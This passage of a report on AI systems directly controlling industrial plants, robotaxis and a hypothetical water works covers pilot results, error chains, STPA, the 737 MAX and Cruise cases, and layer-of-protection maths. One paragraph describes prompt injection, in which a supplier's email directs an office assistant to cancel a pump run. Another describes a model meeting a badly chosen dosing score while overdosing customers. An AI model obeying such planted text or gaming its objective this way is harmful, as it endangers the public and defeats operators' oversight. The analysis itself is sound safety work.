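At ENEOS, the AI sets the positions of the two valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant kept its alarms and interlocks, which block or stop an operation when conditions are unsafe. ENEOS and Yokogawa report that steam use is about 40 per cent lower than under manual control. Sakura says that the system has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model, and that in its first year it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C.

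Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger step at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning controllers jointly run a unit that uses an amine solution to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. It reported that the unit initially used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and needed much less manual intervention. The announcement does not list the valves or setpoints that the controllers may change, or give the length of the test. It shows that a major operator has let AI directly control a hazardous process, but it is weak evidence of how well that control works.

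Almost all of these figures come from the companies that sold or run the systems, and companies seldom publicize failed pilots. The companies have published savings for ENEOS and Fadhili but no record of alarms or near misses, which would give a board more information about safety.

### Language models in the operator's seat

The controllers at ENEOS and Fadhili each learned a specific task. Language-model agents are more general, and researchers are now testing them on work still done mostly by people, such as deciding what to do when a process goes wrong.

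The strongest result comes from Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, used a simulated plant that is a long-standing benchmark in control research. The model could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had prepared, run a set procedure, wait, or shut the plant down in an orderly way, but it could not move a valve directly. Basic automatic control kept the plant within its hard limits in 24 of 39 runs, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at its high-effort setting, did so in all 39. Across four model configurations, 3 of 156 runs ended with the plant's automatic shutdown.

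However, a fixed table of rules with access to the same functions kept the plant running just as well. The model was much better at diagnosis, naming the right cause in all 15 runs that basic control would have lost, while the rule table did so in only 2. The models also intervened in 42 of 60 runs where the right response was to do nothing, and one of those interventions shut the plant down. Each action in that run had passed the automatic checks, but together the actions drained a vessel. Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators.

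Weaker models depend more on the checks around them. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests four small language models on 20 fault scenarios in another simulated plant. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checks on the proposed actions, three of the models reduced this to between 5 and 8. The weakest model had 13 stops without checks, 7 when fixed rules checked its actions, and 15 when a language model checked them. Adding a second AI to review the first therefore does not necessarily make the system safer. Plant stops are expensive, but they are not accidents, because the protective systems have worked as intended.

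In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents turned 50 plain-language requests into sequences of production steps, and 88 per cent of the sequences ran and achieved their purpose. If the water works gave one such request a day to each of its 20 sites, it could expect 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 failures a day. Most might be harmless, but somebody would have to notice them. The design in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) allows for failure by handing control to a safety system if the agents find no acceptable plan in time.

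Robots are harder still. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading agents on 35 science experiments with a simulated robot arm. The agents had to decide what to measure, handle the apparatus and read the instruments through cameras. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4 per cent of the tasks, and four of the seven succeeded on fewer than 9 per cent. On five of the tasks, the researchers also tested the agents with software carrying out the physical operations, and three agents' success rates rose from at most 20 per cent to at least 70 per cent.

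Much of the gap between 41 per cent and Alhazmi's perfect score probably arose because Alhazmi's model chose among actions that engineers had already prepared, while Gao's agents had to work out every movement of the arm. A company that wants to use a language model near equipment can gain more from giving it a short list of tested actions than from using a better model.

### The case for direct control

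The savings matter, but the relevant comparison is between direct control and the same AI in advisory mode, and none of the three companies has published it. The 40 per cent gain at ENEOS is measured against operators working by hand. Operators who followed the AI's advice might have achieved some of that gain, but probably not all of it. They would have had to make an adjustment every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and staff at the plant say that a person cannot work both valves at once, as the AI does.

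Keeping people in charge also carries risks. Alhazmi describes badly handled abnormal situations as a leading contributor to accidents in the process industries, and people handle most of those situations today. Yokogawa argues that ending round-the-clock manual control at ENEOS prevents mistakes. This is plausible for a repetitive task with night shifts, but the company has not published error counts from before and after the change.

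Driverless taxis offer better evidence that direct control can prevent injuries. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

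Waymo employees helped write the study. Its figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to adjust for them. The comparison covers surface streets in a few American cities, not motorways, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The study also covers too few miles to compare death rates. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over this distance at the average human rate. Still, a company that rejects direct AI control on principle would have to justify accepting the higher injury rate.

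### Why results from one operating range do not transfer

Waymo's record supports using driverless taxis on streets like those where the company collected it. That record is not evidence for letting an AI system control a dosing pump, and even within one plant, a good record may apply only to the conditions that produced it.

In the cooling experiments, for example, Luo and colleagues found that two chillers used more energy than one when a building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a unit of cooling power), but less than one at 800 tons. A controller that had learned only from mild weather would apply the wrong rule in a heatwave. The physical system can also change while the weather stays the same. When staff recalibrated the chillers' temperature sensors, the readings jumped, although the water had not changed.

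Safety also depends on the operating range. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, basic control coped with the loss of one raw material at normal production, but the same loss at maximum production led to an automatic shutdown every time. Testing an AI system on this loss only at normal production would therefore have shown very little, because basic control was already enough there.

The water company can estimate how much of the range of river conditions a trial covers. Suppose its engineers divide the river's flow, temperature and acidity into low, medium and high, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A 35-day trial in spring might cover five of them, leaving 22 untested, possibly including cold January floodwater. Running the trial at all 20 sites at once would cover more combinations, but it would also expose every site's customers to the same untested model.

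When a company moves an AI system to another site, it faces the question of direct control again. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that one unit's success is difficult to repeat elsewhere because control systems, configurations and working practices differ. The German chemical company Evonik therefore plans to test its system at a type of plant that it runs in similar versions around the world. The system will first observe and advise, and Evonik will later allow it direct control within defined safety boundaries. The water company's sites share a design, which helps with the pumps, but each site may draw on a different river.

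A company should permit direct control only within a stated range of conditions that its evidence covers, such as particular flows, temperatures and water sources. To widen that range, it would run the model alongside the plant again under the new conditions. When readings leave the range, the system should return to advisory mode. The drawback is that operators then take over the process when it is at its most unusual, perhaps after months of hardly touching it.

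## How does an AI error become physical harm?

An AI error usually passes through several steps before it hurts anyone. A sensor gives a wrong or unfamiliar reading, the AI system misjudges the state of the process, and it sends a wrong command. The actuator carries out the command, the process leaves its safe operating limits, the safeguards fail, and people are exposed to the hazard. The error can be stopped or hidden at each step.

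### The error chain

Suppose that scale coats the acidity sensor for the treated water at one of the water company's sites. The sensor now reports slightly acidic water however much caustic soda the pump adds. The model responds by raising the dose 10 per cent every minute, waiting for a correction that never shows up in the readings. After n minutes:

dose = normal dose × 1.1ⁿ

Each command raises the dose by 10%, so if the safe limit is twice the normal dose, the eighth command exceeds it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Unsafe water leaves the site 30 minutes later, when the model's commanded dose has reached 37 times the normal dose.

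Each of those commands is a reasonable response to the reading. A check that rejects any single change of more than 10 per cent would accept them all, while a fixed maximum dose would block the eighth. Alhazmi's simulated plant had the same weakness in the run where all the actions passed their checks but together they drained a vessel.

| Link | At the water works | What can stop the error | What can hide it |
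|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The coated sensor reports acidic water | A second sensor, or a test of whether the reading moves when the dose does | The false value is an ordinary one |
| Picture of the process | The model treats the water as under-dosed | A separate estimate from the amount of chemical used | The screen shows the dose but not the reasoning behind it |
| Command | The dose rises every minute | A fixed maximum dose | Each step is small |
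| Actuator | The pump delivers what the model asks for | A pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose | The screen shows the commanded flow, not the measured one |
| Safe operating limits | The water becomes caustic | An alarm or interlock with its own sensor | The alarm uses the coated sensor |
| Safeguards | The shut-off valve sticks | Regular tests of the valve | Nobody has needed the valve for years |
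| People | Households draw the water | Closing the supply and warning customers | The first complaints look unrelated |

An unfamiliar reading is harder to deal with than a false one. If floodwater unlike any in the training records reaches the site, the sensor may be accurate, and a second sensor will give the same reading. The company then needs a way to check whether the training records cover such water.

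The second link matters for people as well as software. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, points out that every controller chooses its commands using a model of the process, and that accidents often occur when that model is wrong. An operator who sees only the commanded flow can be as wrong about what the pump is doing as the AI is about the water.

### Drift, badly chosen objectives and tampering

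Unlike a coated sensor, which a technician can find and clean, drift involves no faulty part. CISA and its partners list changes to the production process among the causes of drift, so a company can cause it by making an improvement unrelated to the AI. If the dose rises by 1 per cent a week, it doubles in about 70 weeks, but an operator who compares each week with the last will never see a change worth reporting. Comparing the dose with a fixed baseline from the original trial would reveal the increase. Retraining the model on recent records could make the problem worse, because those records would include the inflated doses as examples of normal practice.

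An AI system can also cause harm by competently pursuing an objective that someone chose badly. Imagine that the company scores the dosing model on two things: the average dose over 24 hours, which should be 10 milligrams per litre, and the electricity the pump uses. If the pump is more efficient at high speed, the model could dose 5 milligrams for 23 hours and 125 milligrams for one:

(23 × 5 + 1 × 125) ÷ 24 = 10

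For an hour each day, customers receive 12.5 times the intended dose, even though the average dose is correct and the electricity bill falls. Every sensor, pump and line of code works. The problem will not appear in the monthly report if the report uses the same average as the model's score. A limit on the dose at every moment would prevent these high doses.

Older software has made this kind of error without machine learning. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile when the chosen one was poorly positioned. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

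An intruder can tamper with any link in the chain, including the training data, the live readings, the model and the software around it. CISA and its partners warn that such changes can bypass safety measures as well as produce wrong outputs. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a supplier's email could contain a line telling the water company's office assistant to cancel Thursday's pump run, which the assistant's account allows it to do.

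Deliberate errors are harder to detect because the attacker can also tamper with the evidence. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, showed operators recordings of normal readings while it changed the machines' speed. An intruder may also silence the alarms on other sensors, which a coating on one sensor would not do.

### STPA and the four kinds of unsafe command

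Engineers traditionally look for danger by dividing a system into parts, asking how each part might fail, and combining the probabilities. Leveson and Thomas accept that this works for most electromechanical equipment, but it works poorly when the parts do what their designers specified and the accident comes from how they interact.

One example of a software error causing physical harm is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that needed its engines to slow its descent and had to shut them off on landing. The sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they were sensitive enough to produce false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

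System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work at MIT, treats accidents like these as failures of control. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as burned customers, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as caustic water leaving a site. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each process and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and why the controller might issue it anyway.

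Leveson and Thomas say that a command can be unsafe in only four ways: it is needed but not given; it is wrong for the situation; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. A description of an unsafe command must include the situation, because the same command can be necessary in one situation and dangerous in another. For example, an aircraft needs to brake after landing, but braking during take-off is dangerous.

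| Kind | Unsafe command in the dosing example | Harm | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model does not stop the pump when water stops flowing through the site | Caustic soda collects in the pipe and surges out when the flow restarts | The pump stops whenever the flow stops, whatever the model commands |
| Wrong | The model orders ten times the normal dose because of a fouled sensor | Caustic water burns customers | The pump's controller refuses any dose above a fixed maximum |
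| Mistimed | The model raises the dose 20 minutes after acidic water arrives | Acidic water goes out untreated and the water behind it gets too much | The model uses only readings less than two minutes old |
| Wrong duration | A high dose for acidic floodwater continues after the river clears | Normal water receives a dose meant for floodwater | A high dose ends after 15 minutes unless a fresh reading justifies it |

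The failure in the last row can happen without the model doing anything. If the pump holds the latest setpoint until another arrives, a connection that breaks during a flood leaves the pump delivering the high dose. An engineer who looked only for bad outputs would miss this, because the model's last output was correct when it was sent.

STPA suits learned models because analysts can list unsafe commands without understanding how the model works internally. The requirements in the table also still apply if the company replaces the model. However, STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts ignore existing safeguards when they list unsafe commands. It also gives no probabilities, so the company needs other methods to decide how much protection each command needs.

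Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are advocates of the method, and their handbook cites workshop presentations but doesn't give the data. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies the method to systems containing AI. They note that no technique can guarantee finding every hazard, and they expect timing and duration errors to be especially difficult because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. Their detailed analysis excludes systems in which the AI is the automatic controller, so a water company would have to analyze those systems itself.

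### How harm spreads beyond one machine

One machine's error can spread through interdependent processes, particularly when there is little slack between them. Suppose a town reservoir below the water works normally holds 12 hours' supply. If the AI dosing model lets a bad batch into it, the company has some time to close valves before all of it reaches homes. A second AI system, which saves money on pumping, learns to keep the reservoir only a quarter full, so it holds three hours' supply. Neither system has failed, and the dosing model makes errors at the same rate as before, but those errors now do more damage. CISA and its partners list this tighter coupling among the risks of AI and warn that it can lead to cascading failures.

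Separate machines can fail together if they rely on the same service. If all 20 sites take river forecasts from one cloud provider, a fault there can give every model the same wrong forecasts. Loss of shared power can also disable a safeguard just when it is needed. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose ventilation should have removed smoke after a battery malfunction, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the ventilation controls, so the valves could not move. The battery's manufacturer had predicted one such malfunction in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

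The dosing model is the strongest link between the sites. The table compares two groups of 20 sites, in which each site has an assumed 1 per cent chance of a serious overdose each year. In the first group, the overdoses have separate causes. In the second, the only cause is a flaw in the shared model that appears at every site or at none.

| In one year | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
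| Expected number of sites with an overdose | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 |
| Chance of an overdose at one site or more | 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% | 1% |
| Chance of an overdose at all 20 sites | 0.01²⁰, effectively zero | 1% |

The average is the same in both columns, so a risk report that gives only expected losses does not show the difference. If the causes are separate, the company should expect an accident at one site every few years and can send engineers and bottled water from the others. If the cause is shared, the company will probably go decades without an accident and then have accidents at all 20 sites at once, leaving no site able to help the others.

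Real sites fall somewhere between the two columns, because some faults are local and a shared flaw that only floodwater exposes will appear only where a river floods. Even if shared flaws account for only a tenth of each site's risk, the chance of all 20 sites failing in the same year is about 0.1 per cent, which is small but not negligible for an event that would poison 20 towns.

Leveson and Thomas describe a milder case on the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars together, blocking the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. Multiplying each car's chance of breaking down would have given a far too low estimate of the chance that they would all fail at once.

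A software update can introduce a shared flaw within minutes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The water company could limit this risk by updating one site first, waiting, and then updating the others in groups. The wait helps only if the conditions that expose the flaw occur during that time. One advantage of the common model is that a correction after an accident at one site can protect the other 19.

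### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show the whole chain from error to physical harm in conventional, non-AI software. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s account, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), draws on the preliminary accident reports.

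The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a program, MCAS, that brought the nose down by directly controlling the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Mechanics installed a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. An earlier repair had left the sensor 21 degrees out of alignment, and the mechanics missed this, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. In flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault, but MCAS used only one. This went against what the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) calls established engineering principles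 and a federal requirement.

The false reading indicated that the aircraft's nose was dangerously high. MCAS commanded the stabiliser to push the nose down for 10 seconds, and the stabiliser moved as commanded. The pilots corrected this with switches on their control wheels. About five seconds after they finished, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, because its designers had programmed it to repeat the command for as long as the reading stayed high.

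MCAS worked only with the wing flaps retracted, so its commands stopped for almost two minutes when the crew extended the flaps. But PBS reports that neither the flight manual nor the training covered MCAS, and the crew retracted the flaps again. MCAS then issued more than 20 further nose-down commands in six minutes. The pilots countered them until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

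The main safeguard was the pilots' ability to recognise the problem and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS command as "major", a class below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond promptly. Its engineers had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column, or the warnings that speed and altitude readings disagreed, that the faulty sensor would also cause. According to a congressional investigation reported by Fortune (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous activation as early as 2012 and had concluded that it could be catastrophic.

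The same sensor was faulty on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but the pilots noticed the automatic movements, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. They did not log the shaking column or the procedure they had used, so the mechanics and the next crew did not know about them, according to the Indonesian findings that the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces.

In the Ethiopian crash, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew cut power to the motor, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest they had restored power by about 32 seconds before impact. They briefly raised the nose, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down for the last time. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the later investigation concluded that the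 crew could not have recovered the aircraft without a suitable procedure or training.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS addressed separate links between error and harm. Euronews (2019) quotes the company as saying that the system would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than pilots could override with the control column. All three measures would make sense for the dosing model, and none depends on how the software decides. A Delaware court later allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety.

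### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The car stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated at Cruise's request, and Exponent provided a technical analysis. Cruise published the results in January 2024.

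A side camera still had the woman's legs in view after the impact, but the software did not keep tracking her as a person. It also classified the collision as a hit to the side of the car, when she had gone underneath. The software therefore selected the response its engineers intended for many minor collisions, which was to pull over and avoid blocking traffic. With no driver on board to remember the pedestrian, the motor and steering carried out the command.

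Pulling over is safe after most collisions but dangerous when somebody is under the car, which therefore makes it a "wrong command" in STPA terms. The response was meant to reduce risk. Engineers who assume that a response designed to be safe is safe in every situation will probably not test it in the situation where it causes harm.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. They played a video of the collision and relied on it to show the dragging, which nobody from Cruise mentioned. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of the video clearly. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November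 it recalled all 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions, since every car with the same software could have made the same mistake.

Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned that month. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It later agreed to pay about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA), and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The collision was not the only cause of Cruise's end, but the loss of its permits had taken its cars off the road while competitors kept operating. Likely fines would have understated the company's exposure by a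 factor of thousands.

The technical fault and the poor disclosure both did damage, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Engineers could correct the collision response within weeks, but regaining the regulators' trust took far longer. A risk assessment that ended at the injury would have left out the loss of trust.

### What the incident record covers

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so the public record is best for cars. That record includes a crash much like the Cruise case. In May 2025 an electric scooter hit an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, in San Francisco, and the rider fell beside it. The robotaxi then moved again and finished its turn before stopping. It did not touch the rider again, and she had only minor injuries, but Zoox recalled 270 vehicles to change how they behave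 after a collision.

In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. A report like this shows that an AI-driven car hurt someone, but not that an AI error was the cause, because a careful human driver might also have hit the child, perhaps at a higher speed.

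There is much less evidence for industrial processes. No public investigation appears to have traced an injury at a chemical plant, power station or water works to a learned controller. That could mean such controllers are safe, few are running, or nobody has identified their part in an accident. The standard US form for recording a workplace injury has fields for what the worker was doing and what object caused the harm, but not for whether AI was controlling that object. Companies also have little reason to publish near misses, such as an incorrect chemical dose that an operator caught in time.

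At this stage, even a complete record showing no accidents would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose AI systems had controlled hazardous processes for a combined 100 plant-years and injured nobody. If the true risk were 3 per cent per plant each year, the chance of a clean record would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The record would therefore make a risk much above 3 per cent unlikely, but most companies would consider even 1 per cent far too high for an accident that could kill members of the public.

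## How much independent protection does an AI controller need?

A clean record is weak evidence that a controller is safe, so engineers in hazardous industries assume that it will sometimes give a dangerous command. They estimate how often this will happen, then calculate how reliable the other safeguards must be to keep harm acceptably rare. The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Companies developed it for conventional equipment, but it also suits AI controllers because the analyst needs to know how often the controller errs, not why.

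### Layer of protection analysis

LOPA follows one accident at a time, from the error that starts it through each safeguard that could stop it:

harm per year = dangerous errors per year × chance that safeguard A fails × chance that safeguard B fails × …

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. If a shut-off valve sticks one in every 100 times it has to close, this probability is 0.01.

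The multiplication works only for independent protection layers, which are safeguards that can each prevent the harm alone and do not share the failure that caused the danger. A GE manual for LOPA software lists four requirements: independence, specificity, dependability and auditability. This means a safeguard must not rely on whatever has gone wrong, must be designed for this particular accident, must have a known failure rate and must be possible to check, so an experienced operator who might notice something odd doesn't qualify.

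Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) spread through the British fuel industry after an accident in December 2005, when a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed and the vapour exploded. The level gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling also failed. The investigators then asked the industry to assess its safeguards systematically, using agreed methods, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

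### The calculation for the water works

Suppose the dosing model at one site orders an unsafe dose once a year. A limit in the pump's controller should block the command, but fails 1 time in 10. A trip, a device that shuts a process down when the process leaves its safe operating range, backs up the limit. This trip has its own acidity sensor and fails 1 time in 100. In advisory mode, an operator also reads each dose before typing it in, and misses 1 unsafe dose in 10.

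| | Advisory mode | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe doses ordered per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the operator misses one | 0.1 | No operator |
| Chance that the pump limit fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the trip fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected harm per year | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

If the company's target is one accident per site in 10,000 years (0.0001 per year), advisory mode just meets it. Direct control needs another tenfold reduction in risk. Across all 20 sites, the company should expect an accident about once in 500 years in advisory mode and, without that reduction, once in 50 years under direct control.

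The operator's figure is the one HSE considers typical of a well-designed system, and HSE puts the best that exceptional care might achieve at 1 miss in 100. But HSE's figure is for an operator who has to act on a demand, such as an alarm with a written response, and someone who accepts routine doses all day may do worse. If the operator misses half of the unsafe doses, expected harm in advisory mode is 0.0005 a year, and the site would already have been missing its target before the company gave the model write access.

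The model's error rate is usually the least certain number. If the model orders an unsafe dose once a month rather than once a year, every result in the table is 12 times as high. LOPA is best at showing whether a plant is short of protection by a factor of ten or a hundred, and the second digit of a result means little.

The company could make up the missing factor of ten by fitting a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Engineers prefer this kind of solution because it removes the danger and doesn't rely on a safeguard working when needed. It may not be possible here, since a pump large enough to treat acidic floodwater at full flow could still overdose the low flow at night. Otherwise the company could add another independent layer that fails no more than 1 time in 10, improve the trip until it fails only 1 time in 1,000, or show that the model errs only once a decade.

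### Safety integrity levels

The general standard for electronic safeguards is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. A companion standard, IEC 61511 (current edition 2016), applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both grade safeguards by safety integrity level (SIL).

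| Level | Fails when needed | Average time between dangerous failures, if it works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The middle column applies to safeguards that the plant needs no more than once a year. For safeguards used more often or constantly, engineers count failures per hour instead. The pump limit in the example is at this once-a-year boundary, and the trip behind it should be needed only once in ten years. If the model ordered an unsafe dose every week, the company could no longer use the simple multiplication for the pump limit.

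A safety integrity level (SIL) describes a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, including any power or compressed air it needs. A supplier may advertise a "SIL 2 sensor", but HSE points out that the buyer still has to confirm the level of the whole function. A trip that fails 1 time in 100 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Improving it to 1 in 1,000 would probably mean duplicating the sensor and the valve.

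The level also depends on maintenance. Suppose the trip's valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and nobody finds out until the next test. If the company tests the valve yearly, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that it is stuck when needed is 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01. If the company tests it every five years, the chance is 2.5 ÷ 50 = 0.05, which makes accidents five times as likely with the same equipment.

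An AI controller normally belongs to the ordinary control system, which runs the process from day to day. In a LOPA, IEC 61511 does not let a company assume that this system causes dangerous failures less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Kenexis, a safety engineering consultancy, describes this limit as probably the most disputed sentence in the standard. A company that needs to assume a lower failure rate has to treat the controller as a safety system and build it to stricter rules. Without doing this, the company cannot enter "one unsafe dose in 100 years" and remove the trip, however good the dosing model is.

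According to Kenexis, a company may also claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the control system, and may count the system only twice in one accident scenario. In the dosing example, the model's error and the pump limit already account for both uses. More software limits in the same control system may still be worth having, but they cannot provide the missing tenfold reduction.

### When the AI and the trip share a sensor

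Suppose the company saves money by connecting the trip to the acidity sensor that the model already uses. If scale then coats the sensor, the trip and the model both get the same wrong reading, so the trip's chance of failure in this accident is 1 instead of 0.01.

If a share s of the model's unsafe doses comes from a faulty reading of that sensor, then under direct control:

harm per year = 1 × 0.1 × [s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.01]

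| Share of unsafe doses caused by the shared sensor | Expected harm per year | Compared with separate sensors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | Same |
| 1% | 0.002 | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.011 | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.05 | About 50 times |

Even if the sensor causes only 1 per cent of the errors, harm doubles. The shared sensor matters more when the trip is otherwise more reliable. A trip that normally failed 1 time in 1,000 would be about 11 times as likely to fail. If half of the errors come from the sensor, the expensive trip fails about half the time it is needed, and most of the remaining protection comes from the pump limit, which still works because it compares the command with a fixed number and needs no reading of the water. In advisory mode, the shared sensor would also weaken the operator's check, because the operator sees the same false value.

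HSE's list of things safeguards can share includes not only sensors but also power supplies, wiring routes, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff. If one technician calibrates two separate sensors with the same contaminated solution, both fail together. IEC says the draft third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on such common causes of failure. A spare controller running identical software can take over when the hardware breaks, but it will repeat a software error.

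The company also has to check which AI systems can change the safeguards. The coding assistant in the water company's inventory writes programs for the pump controllers, which contain the pump limit. If one faulty program can both order a high dose and delete the limit, the order and the limit are not independent, even if the analysis lists them in separate rows. The trip should therefore run on equipment that no AI system can write to.

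### What testing can prove

The water company might try to meet its target by showing that the model errs only once a decade. Suppose that dangerous errors happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in a test of T hours is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

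e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

After T hours without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/T. To show a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours, it needs 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. If one failure occurs during the test, it needs about 54 years. Either result would place a continuously operating controller only at the bottom of SIL 1.

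The field test at ENEOS lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 840, or one failure per 280 hours, so the test alone could not rule out a dangerous error every 12 days. Nothing suggests that the controller was that bad. ENEOS reports four years of operation without problems caused by the model, which would lower the bound to about one error in 16 months. But that bound holds only for a single model running in unchanged conditions, and the plant put a revised model into service after the trial.

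The water company can collect evidence faster with 20 sites. It needs 30 site-years to show that the model orders fewer than one unsafe dose per site in ten years, and 20 sites provide that in 18 months. The model can run alongside the operators during that time, so customers face no extra risk. This is probably the best test available to the company, but a log of commands doesn't show how the water would have responded to them. The sites may also share a mild winter, so that none of them tests the model in the conditions that expose its flaw. The company must also restart the count for every new version of the model.

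The model also has a good chance of failing the test. If its true rate were exactly one unsafe dose in ten years, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 site-years without one. A model with a true rate of one in 100 years would pass about 74 per cent of the time. In practice, a company needs a model roughly ten times better than the claim it wants to prove.

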